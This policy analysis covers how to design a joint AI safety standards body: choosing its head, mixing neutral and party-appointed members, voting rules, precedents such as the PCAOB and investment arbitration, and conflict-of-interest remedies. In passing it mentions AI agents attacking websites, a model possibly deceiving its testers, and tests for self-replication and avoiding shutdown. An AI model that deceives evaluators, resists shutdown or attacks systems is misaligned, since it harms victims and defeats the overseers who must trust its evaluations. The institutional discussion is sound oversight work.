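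Judging by the names, the companies seem to want someone who can deal with governments. Krishnan and Prabhakar served presidents of different parties, and neither is known for testing AI models. Their experience would suit a standards body better than a testing laboratory, and the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to, because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The companies would do better to decide whether the Authority will run tests before they choose anyone.

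Several candidates would also need checking for conflicts of interest. An investor such as Friedberg may own stakes in AI companies. Christiano sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of the three founders. Barnes would be advising on the qualifications for auditors while running an organisation that might want to qualify. These ties don't make them unsuitable, but the companies would have to decide which ones to accept, and that decision would affect their own interests.

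### Four kinds of head

A respected outsider, such as Rice, has the authority to get a minister or a chief executive on the telephone, and usually has no history with any laboratory. But a good reputation can lead people to skip the usual checks. This happened at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors. The SEC chose William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, as its first chair. He resigned within weeks, after the press reported that he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. The SEC's chairman had known about this role but had not told his fellow commissioners before they voted.

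A former lab executive knows how a developer works, so she can tell whether a missing log is normal and whether a safeguard really takes three months to build. But she may still have some of the same stakes as lab staff, and her former lab's competitors would worry about letting her see their unreleased models. Anthropic and Google would therefore find it hard to accept a former OpenAI executive unless she had left long ago, and by then her knowledge would be out of date.

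A safety advocate who has publicly called advanced AI dangerous and urged companies to do more about it is likely to look hard for problems and unlikely to be won over by a friendly briefing. If she ran the body, developers would probably say that she had made up her mind before the first test. Even if they were wrong, the body would have to spend time defending her impartiality as well as its findings.

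A career regulator knows how to run inspections, protect confidential evidence and write decisions that survive appeal. FINRA has often chosen such people. Mary Schapiro, Richard Ketchum and Robert Cook all held senior posts at the SEC before they ran it. But a regulator may know little about AI and may have come to see an industry as its companies do.

Experience as a regulator does not make someone neutral. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, but he spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and has no background in technology, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) notes. Four days before his appointment, he publicly rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He also said that existing laws could deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence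 Force'*. He has since been tough on particular incidents, and MeriTalk quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A head can hold a firm view on policy and still press companies over individual cases, although it is too early to know what his task force will recommend.

A head's perceived bias also affects how people receive her findings. If a former lab executive calls a model dangerous, or a safety advocate calls one safe, people are likely to take notice because the finding goes against the expected bias. The opposite findings are easier to dismiss. An outsider or a regulator without a known position can publish good or bad news with roughly equal credibility.

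### Should the head be neutral or committed?

The best reason to choose a neutral head is that a joint body depends on competitors telling it things they would not tell each other. If OpenAI thinks the head favours Anthropic, it has reason to hand over as little as its agreement allows. A neutral head also makes findings harder to dismiss, since a company that dislikes a report has to dispute the evidence. Both advantages matter more for a voluntary body than for one with legal powers. A regulator that can compel a company to produce its logs needs less of the company's trust, while the Standards Authority may have little besides trust to rely on.

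The main objection to a neutral head is that she may favour one side without intending to. If she cannot read the logs herself, she relies on others to explain them and may defer to whoever briefs her best. The people who know most about an incident usually work for the company involved. She may also try to be fair by settling halfway between the company and its critics, which lets either side shift the result by starting from a more extreme position.

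A committed head would be less likely to make this mistake, because she would want to know what the briefing had left out. Motivation matters in this work because a test may find no sign of danger either when the model is safe or when the test is weak. Someone who expects to find a problem is more likely to try another method before accepting a reassuring answer. Many committed candidates also know the technology well. Some have already given up money or a job over safety, which suggests they could withstand pressure from a company.

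A committed head may stop checking once she has found the bad news she expected. If she issues a prominent warning that turns out to be wrong, companies may cooperate less with the next inquiry, and the public may ignore the next warning. In resisting pressure, she can also start to resist evidence. And she may protect whichever company she thinks is most careful, as some lab staff do.

A neutral head can make up for much of what she lacks by hiring. She can appoint a deputy who understands frontier models, assign some evaluators to challenge every reassuring conclusion, and insist on original logs rather than a company's summary. A committed head will find it harder to win over distrustful companies through hiring. This favours a neutral head for a voluntary joint body, provided she knows enough to recognise a poor explanation and her deputy can put disagreements on record. The choice is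 closer for a body with strong legal powers. The evidence for either view is mostly reasoning and experience from other fields, because AI oversight bodies are too new to offer a useful comparison.

### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026 critics questioned whether the existing evaluators were neutral enough for the job. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the established safety-testing groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out some people at METR for their ties to those companies and to the effective altruism movement. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI foundation's board. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

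METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former lab employees are well suited to judging what a model can do.

The critics complained that ties to effective altruism might make an evaluator too alarmed about AI, and that ties to a developer might make her too lenient towards that developer. METR's reply about funding covers one kind of company tie but not ties to effective altruism. Its reply about timing is a fair defence of the finished investigation, unless the appointment was already under discussion during it. That reply does not cover new inquiries into OpenAI, where an investigator whose spouse helps to oversee the company would have an obvious conflict.

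Some people who want much stricter limits on AI also object to the evaluators, whom they consider too soft. They argue that evaluators and lab staff share friends, employers and beliefs, and that an organisation that needs a company's permission to test its models cannot really confront it. Others answer that expertise is scarce, that staff also move between industry and regulators in finance, and that critics should point to bad decisions instead of friendships. A friendship is weak evidence that a particular report is wrong, but a body choosing its head does not need proof of bias to prefer an about equally good candidate who has no such ties.

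The alternatives to the existing evaluators have ties of their own. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations "all lean into that performance-only view of the world". He said they miss problems such as security flaws in the code that models write. He may be right, but his firm would benefit if its approach became the standard. Krishnan suggested bringing in the programmer John Carmack, whom he called a "coding god". Carmack has no obvious link to effective altruism, but he founded an AI start-up in 2022 and so has a stake in the industry.

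The White House preferred to leave much of this to the companies. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official said, arguing that they had the expertise and should reach a consensus. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary reporting but said "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient". By his reasoning, even a head everyone trusted would need powers that did not depend on the companies' consent.

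### Three boards that have been tried

Bodies in auditing, finance and air pollution research all had to combine industry knowledge with independence, and each chose a different kind of board.

Exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, which guarantees some expertise but leaves accountants in a minority. A chair chosen from these two must not have practised as an accountant for at least five years before joining the board. Members work full-time and cannot share in an accounting firm's profits, though they can receive fixed payments such as a pension. The SEC appoints them after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

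An AI body could easily copy the limit of two members in five. The five-year rule would be harder to copy, because anyone who met it today would have left her company by the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. She would have no inside experience of working on current frontier models. A gap of a year or two and the sale of all shares might be a better compromise for the head. Rules about the board also do little to control the staff, as the PCAOB discovered when former and current employees leaked confidential inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG.

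FINRA gives the industry a larger role. Its board includes its chief executive, ten governors from the industry and a larger number of public governors, who have no material business ties to brokerage firms. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three. The other three come from particular parts of the business, such as firms linked to investment funds. The whole board chooses the chief executive, so the industry governors take part in the decision but cannot make it alone.

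Reserved seats would partly answer the complaint from Cohere's chief executive that the largest developers want to write the rules for everyone. But a board could hardly copy FINRA's elections with only a few frontier developers, because one company might fill a whole category. A majority of public governors would also offer less protection without an equivalent of the SEC, since the founders might pick governors likely to side with them without breaking any rule.

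The Health Effects Institute is probably the nearest precedent for joint funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and each side has traditionally supplied about half of its core funding. An independent board oversees the work. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired during the Watergate scandal. One committee selects research projects and another reviews the results, so the people who chose a study do not also judge it.

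The institute faced a hard test in the late 1990s, after the EPA used evidence such as a Harvard study of six American cities to justify tighter limits on fine particles in the air. The study had linked the particles to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the data, so Harvard turned to the institute, which chose an outside team to reanalyse the study. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original result, even though carmakers helped to fund the institute and many in industry disliked the finding.

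This is only one case, and the institute had advantages an AI body would lack. It does not approve products or recommend policies, so a single report rarely blocks a company's plans. Its two funders also wanted different things, which made it harder for either to steer the work. The Standards Authority's three founders have more interests in common. Adding a funder with different interests, such as a government or an insurer, might protect the Authority's head more than adding another AI company would.

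### Appointing and removing the head

The parties should agree on the rules for choosing the head before they discuss names, because a rule written with a candidate in mind tends to suit that candidate. They first have to decide who nominates candidates. If the companies draw up the shortlist, an independent board can choose only among people the companies find acceptable. A nominating committee with a majority of independent members could consult the companies and still keep control of the list.

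A company should be able to object to a candidate who has a real conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor. But letting companies veto candidates without giving reasons removes many good ones, especially as membership grows. If each company independently rejected a quarter of all candidates, about 42% would survive three companies and only 6% would survive ten. The survivors would also tend to be people who had never antagonised anyone. Before the SEC chose Webster for the PCAOB, the early favourite was John Biggs, a pension-fund chief who wanted stricter rules for auditors. He lost support after the accounting industry and its allies in Congress objected. A safer rule would let a company state its objection in writing and leave the decision to the independent board members.

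The head's term should be long enough for them to finish difficult cases and remain in office after an unpopular report. PCAOB members serve five years and can serve a second term, but a head who hopes for reappointment may be cautious towards the people who decide on it. A single term of five or six years would avoid this. The body also needs a deputy who can take over at short notice. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Fall gave no public reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*.

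A long term offers little protection if somebody can dismiss the head at will. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC replaced the whole board around the start of 2018, dismissed the new chair in 2021 and pressed the next chair to resign in 2025. For a joint AI body, the charter should list the grounds for removal, such as misconduct, incapacity or a hidden conflict of interest. Disagreement with a finding should never be a ground for removal. The charter should also require a published explanation and a vote of the independent board members, in which a company under investigation has no vote.

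The last decision is whether the head may later join a member company. The law bars former PCAOB members from practising before the board for one year, which stops them from representing a firm there but not from working for one. An AI body should probably go further, since the prospect of a job at a developer can make heads lenient, as it can evaluators. A ban of about two years on working for, advising or taking shares from any member would weaken that incentive. It would also put off some good candidates, particularly those in mid-career, so the body may have to pay the head during part of the ban.

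## Choosing members: neutral people, party appointees or both

The parties that run a joint body will usually want to appoint some of its members. This can help because party appointees often know more than neutral people and have a reason to look for evidence that supports their side. But they also lean towards that side when they judge the evidence. How much harm this does depends on whether the appointees lean in different directions and on how the panel turns their views into a decision.

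### Why opposed advocates may search harder

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why an organisation might rely on partisans. In their model, a decision-maker can side with either of two opposing causes or leave things as they are. For example, a panel might tighten a company's safeguards, relax them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening, for relaxing, for both or for neither. Evidence on only one side justifies a change, but evidence on both sides cancels out, so the panel leaves the safeguards alone. Investigators must work to find evidence, but the panel cannot observe their effort and can base their pay only on the decision it reaches.

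Suppose the panel hires one investigator to look for evidence both for tightening the safeguards and for relaxing them. If it pays her the same whatever happens, she has no financial reason to search. If it pays her when the safeguards stay as they are, she can earn the money by finding nothing. The remaining option is to pay her when the safeguards change. But once she has found evidence for tightening, evidence for relaxing would cancel it and cost her the reward, so she has little reason to look for it.

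This can be expensive. Suppose each search takes the investigator $10,000 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of turning up evidence. If she searches on one side only, there is a 40% chance of a change. If she searches on both, a change requires evidence for exactly one side, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward for a change must be at least $125,000 to make it worthwhile for her. At that reward, she would earn $60,000 on average for $20,000 worth of effort. If each search had a 60% chance of success, a second search would reduce the chance of a change from 60% to 48%, so no reward for a change could persuade her to do it.

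The panel could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if the decision goes her way. An advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of the time. A reward of about $41,700 is enough to cover her effort. The panel pays about $20,000 on average for both searches, a third of what the single investigator would cost. The advocates also keep searching when evidence is easy to find, because neither loses anything by finding more evidence for her own side.

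The argument is weaker for a body that can pay for work as well as for decisions. A joint body can pay salaries, and its head can read an evaluator's test records to see how hard she tried. Even so, evaluators may care about outcomes for the sake of their careers, whatever the body pays them for. In a later model, *Partisan Advocates*, pay can depend on the information an expert provides, and partisans still cost less to hire than impartial experts. This is plausible, since people who want their side to win need less incentive to work for it.

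The model also requires a neutral decision-maker to weigh the evidence and advocates who are about equally able to find it. The second condition would often fail in AI. If a company's advocate has a 40% chance of finding evidence and an outside critic without access to the logs has a 10% chance, the company alone will have evidence 36% of the time and the critic alone 6%. The company would win six times as often, even if equal evidence existed on each side. The critic would need the same access as the company for the contest to be informative.

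Both arrangements give people a reason to hide evidence. The single investigator would find evidence for both sides 16% of the time, and she could hide one side's evidence to earn her reward. Being able to do this would make her search harder, because a second find could no longer lose her the reward. But the panel would then change safeguards that it should have left alone. An advocate who finds evidence against her own side will also want to hide it. This does little harm if her opponent can find the same evidence, but a lot if she alone controls the records, as a company usually does after an AI incident. So a joint body that uses advocates needs a duty to hand over unfavourable evidence, with a penalty large enough to make people obey it.

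### Bias and error on a panel

Advocates present evidence for somebody else to judge. Party appointees on a panel judge it themselves, so their biases enter the result directly. A simple model shows when a panel can tolerate this. Suppose the members each score a model's danger from 0 to 100 and the panel takes the average. If their random errors are independent, the panel's typical error is:

error = √(mean bias² + individual error variance / number of members)

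The mean bias is the average of the members' leanings, and the individual error variance is the square of one member's typical random error. In the invented panels below, the typical random error is 12 points for neutral members and 5 for partisans, because partisans know the systems better.

| Panel of two | Mean bias | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral members | 0 | √(0 + 144/2) | 8.5 |
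| Partisans with biases of +10 and −10 | 0 | √(0 + 25/2) | 3.5 |
| Partisans who both have a bias of −10 | −10 | √(100 + 25/2) | 10.6 |

The partisans in the second and third rows are equally knowledgeable and equally biased, and the panels differ only in that the biases cancel in one of them. They need not cancel perfectly, since partisans this well informed would be more accurate than the neutral members as long as their mean bias stayed below about 7.7 points. Adding members does not help when everyone leans the same way. Ten partisans with a bias of −10 would still have an error of about 10.1.

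A panel of appointees from several AI companies may be balanced on some questions but not on others. When the panel judges OpenAI's model, appointees from Anthropic and Google might be harder on it than OpenAI's own appointee, and their biases might roughly cancel. But when it decides how strict the tests should be for everyone, all three companies may prefer tests that don't delay their releases, so their biases wouldn't cancel. For opposition on that question, the body would need a member from a group that weak tests harm, such as an insurer or a company that AI agents have attacked.

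The body can also reach an error of 3.5 by giving its neutral members enough access and training to cut their random error from 12 to 5. They then do as well as the opposed partisans, and nobody has to estimate whether the partisans' biases cancel. The case for partisans is therefore strongest where neutral people cannot get the knowledge in time.

The formula also makes partisan members look better than they should, because it is based on honest scores. A member who knows that the panel will average the scores has a reason to exaggerate, since each extra point moves a two-person average by half a point. Suppose the member with a bias of −10 lowers her score by another 20 points while her opponent stays at +10. The mean bias becomes −10 and the error rises to 10.6, the same as if both had started with a bias of −10. Her opponent might exaggerate too, but there is no reason to expect him to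 do so by the same amount. If each member sets a score by guessing how far the other will exaggerate, the scores may have little to do with the AI model being evaluated.

A panel can limit exaggeration by adding a neutral member and using the middle score instead of the average. A partisan who already gives the lowest score cannot change the middle score by going lower. But if both partisans take extreme positions, the middle score will nearly always be the neutral member's, and the panel's error will be close to her 12 points. The partisans' knowledge then helps only if they share it with her during the discussion. Members' errors also may not be independent, because two members who rely on the same company-run test will tend to be wrong together, whoever appointed them.

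### Party-appointed arbitrators

International investment arbitration has used party appointees for decades. When a foreign investor has a dispute with a government, each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, Van den Berg (2015) defended his 2009 count, which covered about 150 awards and decisions. In 34 of them, the losing side's appointee wrote a separate opinion. He found no case in which the winning side's appointee did so. If appointees dissented regardless of who chose them, about half of the 34 opinions should have come from the winning side's appointees.

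The count is striking, but critics have good objections to how van den Berg interpreted it. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, points out that he counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that accepted the result. In one case, the arbitrator disagreed only with how often interest should compound. Rogers also notes that 78% of the tribunals in the count were unanimous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that appointees always vote for their side. Van den Berg had already replied to earlier critics who made the same point about unanimity. In his 2015 article, he wrote that the comparable rate of dissent in commercial arbitration was only about 8%, and that these critics had not explained why every separate opinion came from the loser's appointee.

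A larger study found a weaker pattern, though appointees who dissented still mostly favoured their own side. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, followed 472 arbitrators in cases completed by 2022 and found a dissent in 14% of cases. In their first dissents, investors' appointees favoured investors 70% of the time, and governments' appointees favoured governments 76% of the time. Part of the gap between these figures and 100% may come from how the researchers chose and classified cases.

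It is less clear that appointees change many results. When an appointee dissents alone, the other two arbitrators have outvoted her. She would have more influence in unanimous cases, where she might have persuaded the others to reduce the damages in exchange for her vote, but this cannot be detected by counting dissents.

Peinhardt and Miller also found that after a first dissent, arbitrators were 11 percentage points more likely to be appointed by investors, 28 points more likely to be appointed by governments, and 17 points less likely to preside. The study does not show that the dissents caused this, since people with a partisan reputation might have had such careers anyway. But it fits the suspicion that some arbitrators dissent to attract future appointments. In a joint AI body, limiting members to a single term would remove that incentive, as it would for the head. *A question of impartiality*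 (2020) similarly proposes a permanent court for investment disputes, whose judges would have fixed salaries and long, non-renewable terms and would still be free to dissent.

Appointees may favour their side because a party can pick someone who already agrees with it, or because the appointment itself can shift their judgement. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) tested the second possibility with an experiment on arbitration professionals. They asked participants to imagine arbitrating a dispute, varied at random who had appointed the arbitrator, and asked how the two sides should share the costs. An earlier summary, Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (2016), puts the number of participants at 266. Those who imagined that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay than those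 who did not know who had appointed them.

The researchers assigned the appointments at random, so the parties' choice of sympathetic people cannot explain the gap. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment similarly favoured the side they believed had hired them. However, the arbitrators were answering a short survey about costs, and Rogers cites another researcher's warning that this is very different from working on a case for two or three years. In real cases, arbitrators also deliberate with colleagues, who may correct them or give way to them.

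Puig and Strezhnev's result suggests that a body could reduce bias by not telling members who nominated them. This might work for outside experts if a neutral office collected nominations from the companies and approached the candidates itself, although some experts would guess who had nominated them once they heard the arguments. It wouldn't work for company employees, since someone from OpenAI knows which company she comes from. Blinding also wouldn't stop a party from nominating people who already agree with it. To address that, a neutral office could choose members from a list that all the parties have had a chance to comment on.

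Rogers accepts that party appointees are biased, but argues that they can still improve a tribunal. Arbitrators belong to a small profession that values politeness and agreement, so three neutral ones may settle too quickly on the same mistake. A party appointee acts as a devil's advocate by challenging the emerging consensus. She also balances the other side's appointee and makes sure somebody on the tribunal understands her side's point of view. This argument applies well to AI safety, where many of the people qualified to sit on a panel know one another and share assumptions. Its weakness is that a party appointee may challenge only what hurts her side, rather than whatever the group believes, as a devil's advocate is supposed to.

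Parties also trust a process more when they help choose who runs it. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79% of respondents said that party appointments gave parties more confidence in arbitration. Brower goes further in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, a reply to van den Berg's original count, and treats the right to choose arbitrators as part of what makes the system legitimate. A voluntary AI body would need that confidence, because a company that distrusts it can leave. But the survey and Brower's argument concern the parties to a dispute. People who use AI systems, or suffer from their failures, have no appointee, and party appointments may make them trust the body less.

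Either side would also find it hard to give up party appointments alone. Rogers reports that the arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each fears the other will not. Both parties might prefer an impartial tribunal, but neither wants to appoint an impartial person while the other appoints a loyal one. The founders of a joint body could avoid this by agreeing on the appointment rule before the first dispute.

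Party appointees' loyalty is especially dangerous in a body that holds secrets, because they may pass those secrets to the party that chose them. In a boundary dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, Slovenia's appointee was allegedly recorded revealing the tribunal's private deliberations to Slovenia's side and discussing strategy with it. A company's appointee on an AI panel could similarly leak information about a competitor's unreleased model. This is a reason to restrict what appointees see, even if their opinions are welcome.

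### Two evenly divided commissions

The US Federal Election Commission enforces the rules on campaign money. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three of them, and most important actions need four votes. Congress chose this design so that neither party could use the commission against the other. It also means that three commissioners from one party can block almost anything. Deadlocks over enforcement were fairly uncommon in the commission's earlier decades but became much more frequent after about 2008, as its members disagreed more deeply about what the law should restrict.

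When the Federal Election Commission deadlocks, the case usually ends without a penalty, so an even split favours the accused. An AI panel with equal numbers from two sides would have the same problem unless its charter settled what happens after a tied vote. Whether a tie allows a model to go on sale or makes it wait, the side that wants that outcome needs only half the votes. Vacancies can stop such a commission altogether. In 2025 the Federal Election Commission fell below four members and could no longer vote on enforcement.

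The International Joint Commission has the same number of members and a much better record of agreement. The United States and Canada created it by a 1909 treaty to prevent and settle disputes over the rivers and lakes along their border. Each country appoints three commissioners. Before taking office, they solemnly declare that they will perform their duties impartially, and they are supposed to act as a single body rather than as two delegations. They usually reach a consensus and have rarely split along national lines. Expert boards, with members from both countries, do much of the technical work.

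The declaration may help, because a commissioner can cite it when her government wants a favour, but it probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Many of the commission's reports are recommendations that the two governments can ignore, so a government loses little when a report goes against it. The governments also choose most of the questions they send to the commission, and may leave the most bitter disputes to their diplomats. Since each country is upstream on some rivers and downstream on others, a principle that helps it in one case may hurt it in the next. American election commissioners, by contrast, think they know which party a strict rule would hurt.

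An AI body run by several governments could use the Canadian-American design for questions on which its members expect to be on both sides over time. Two countries that both have frontier developers might agree on how to preserve evidence after an incident, because either could be the victim next time. The design would be less reliable if one country built nearly all the models and the others mainly used them. Under the treaty, if the commissioners divide evenly on a question that governments have referred to them, each national group reports separately to its own government. This rule is useful because the governments at least receive the evidence and the reasons for disagreement, even without a joint conclusion.

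### What mixed teams do well

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied a very different kind of mixed group, Wikipedia editors. They estimated editors' political leanings from the articles they had worked on, then compared the mix of leanings behind each article with its quality. Articles with a politically balanced mix of strongly partisan editors tended to be better than those whose editors all leaned one way or were all moderate. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. The mixed teams argued more, often about the content.

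The study supports the idea that opposed partisans can produce better work than like-minded people. It is observational, however, so good articles may have attracted a wider range of editors. Wikipedia's circumstances are also unusually favourable, because editors must cite published sources, anyone can correct a mistake later, and no product launch depends on the text. An AI panel could adopt a similar sourcing rule by requiring members to support every claim with a log or a test result, but it couldn't keep revising its conclusions, because a company needs to know whether it can release its model.

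Working together does not necessarily bring people closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an exercise with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. In 2023 they spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

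Ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from an earlier tournament. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much.

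The questions in these exercises were about events decades away, which no panel could check. An evaluation covers narrower questions, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help. Even on evidence due by 2030, the two groups in the 2023 exercise mostly cared about different things. The questions that mattered most to the worried participants tended to be about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those that mattered most to the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups cared whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. People who disagree about the future might therefore be able to design a test of such abilities together, provided they do so before they know the result. The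 test is unlikely to settle their wider disagreement, since the Institute estimated that one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Scientists who have worked with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those who said it was complicated had learned under which conditions each side's theory held. A joint body could count this as success. A report showing that a safeguard works against ordinary users but fails against skilled attackers is more useful than a compromise score, and opposing members may be well placed to write it.

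### Matching the decision rule to the members

Majority voting works well for neutral members, because one person's mistake is unlikely to decide the case, but it works less well when several appointees share a bias. Suppose a developer was at fault in an incident, and each of three neutral members has an independent 80% chance of recognising this. By majority vote, they would reach the right answer about 90% of the time. If two company appointees who always vote to clear the developer join them, the panel reaches the right answer only when all three neutral members recognise the fault, and the chance of that is 51%. If the two appointees always vote against each other instead, their votes cancel out and the chance is again about 90%.

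A limit of two industry members in five, like the PCAOB's limit on accountants, guarantees less than it appears to, because the three neutral members can still lose most of their power if they must all agree to win a vote. The founders should consider how the appointees are likely to vote on the most important questions, as well as how many seats they hold.

Requiring unanimity protects every member from being outvoted, and a report that everyone has signed is hard to dismiss. The rule can suit opposing experts settling a timeline or a test procedure, where a disagreement often means that something needs checking. It works badly when party appointees must decide whether a company was at fault, because that company's appointee can block the finding or demand softer language in return for signing. Even if three neutral members each had an independent 80% chance of recognising a fault, all three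 would recognise it only 51% of the time.

A neutral chair with a casting vote suits a panel with one appointee from each side. The casting vote prevents deadlock and gives each appointee a reason to be moderate, because she needs to persuade the chair. Investment tribunals work in roughly this way. But the quality of the panel's decisions then depends on the chair, who may know less about the system than either appointee. The parties should therefore choose the chair together or let an independent board do so, and the chair, like a neutral head, will need her own technical staff.

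Published dissent can accompany any of these rules except unanimity, and is most valuable on a mixed panel. Readers can see which facts the members agreed on and where they disagreed. They can also give less weight to a dissent that favours the member's own side and more to one that goes against it. However, members may write dissents to please future employers. Van den Berg also complains that some arbitrators sign an award as unanimous and then surprise their colleagues with a dissent weeks later. A joint body could require members to circulate dissents before the final vote and identify the evidence they rely on. It could remove company secrets from a published dissent but should not be able to hide that someone dissented.

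### Separating facts, interpretation and decisions

A panel can have different members at different stages of its work. Party appointees are most useful in finding facts, because they know where to look and have a reason to keep looking. After an attack by AI agents, the developer's engineers can explain its logs, and the victim's engineers can show what happened on their systems. Each side can challenge gaps in the other's account. A neutral person should keep the record and make sure both sides see the same evidence, subject to secrecy rules. Air accident investigators already let manufacturers help establish the facts but not write the conclusions.

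Questions of interpretation are harder to assign. Whether a model meant to deceive its testers, or whether an engineer should have noticed a warning, leaves a lot of room for allegiance bias, but a neutral member may miss something an insider would notice. One solution is for neutral members to write down their assessments separately, hear from appointees on opposing sides, and then record what made them change their minds. This lets the appointees correct errors without being able to skew an average with exaggerated scores. The written records also make it easier to see later whether one side's appointees had unusual influence.

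Neutral people should normally make the final decision. By then the evidence is on the record and both sides have had the chance to interpret it, so a party that votes adds its preference about the outcome but little new knowledge. Parties, particularly governments, may still refuse to join without some votes. In that case, the charter could give opposed sides equal numbers of votes, keep enough neutral members to decide every case on which those sides disagree, and take away the vote of any party whose conduct is under review.

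Some work does not need party appointees. A neutral team can run an automatically scored test, although appointees from opposing sides could help beforehand by agreeing on which problems to include and what score would count as dangerous.

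## Setting conflict-of-interest rules and borrowing staff from labs

A body that refused to hire anyone with a tie to an AI developer could hire very few people who had worked on a frontier model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) reject such a ban for embedded evaluators because too few people have the expertise. They expect disclosure and managing particular conflicts to matter more. A joint body therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ties it can accept. Staff declare their ties, an official classifies them, and the body chooses a remedy for each. Staff declare their ties again for each new case.

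### Declaring ties

The declaration should cover every company that a case could affect, not just the one under review. Arizona State University's *Evaluation Committee Disclosure Statement* (2021), a form for people who help the university choose suppliers, bars anyone with a substantial interest in any firm that may bid. It also treats a relative's conflict as the committee member's own. Someone with shares in one bidder could help it by giving another a low score, and an evaluator with shares in a rival AI lab could do the same.

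Shares are the easiest tie to describe, though the body has to ask about options, unvested shares and stakes in private investment funds as well as ordinary holdings. Jobs need more care, and staff should list their employers over, say, the last five years, along with any offer or discussion of a future job, including an informal promise of a post. Family ties include a spouse or close relative who works for a developer, owns its shares or sits on one of its boards. People often overlook consulting and research funding because some of it comes as free computing or early access to a model instead of money.

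The declarations should go to a conflicts officer who answers to the independent members of the board. If a company's appointee received them, the company would learn a great deal about the finances of the people who judge it. But companies should be able to tell the officer about ties that a candidate has left out, since they may know who has been talking to their recruiters. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for licensed organisations that check AI systems against set requirements. Under that proposal, a company could challenge the choice of evaluator by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement.

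### Choosing a remedy

To classify a tie, the officer needs to know how much the person could gain or lose, how recent the tie is, and how much discretion the person will have in the case. Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 in an index fund, and one lab makes up 2% of the fund. Her stake in the lab is $4,000, so a 20% fall in the lab's share price would cost her $800, and disclosure is enough. An evaluator with $3 million of the lab's shares would lose $600,000 from the same fall, so disclosure is clearly not enough.

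The body has four main remedies. It can publish or record the tie, recuse the person from particular cases, ask her to sell or give up the interest, or exclude her from the job. The table suggests a starting point for each kind of tie.

| Tie | Usual remedy | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company under review | Recusal, or sale before the case begins | Exclude her from senior posts if she will not sell |
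| Shares in a competitor | Disclosure, and supporting work only | Recuse her if the case could clearly move customers between the two |
| A broad index fund | Disclosure | Ask her to sell if the fund holds mostly AI companies |
| A past job at the company | Recusal for one or two years | Extend it if she built the system or managed the people involved |
| A job offer or talks about one | Recusal as soon as talks begin | Dismiss her if she hid them |
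| A spouse or close relative at the company | Recusal from its cases | Choose someone else if she would be head of the body |
| Consulting for the company | End the contract, then recusal for one or two years | Extend it if she advised on the safeguards under review |
| Research funding from the company | Recusal if it pays for her own work, disclosure if it goes to her department | Recuse her if her post depends on the department's grant |
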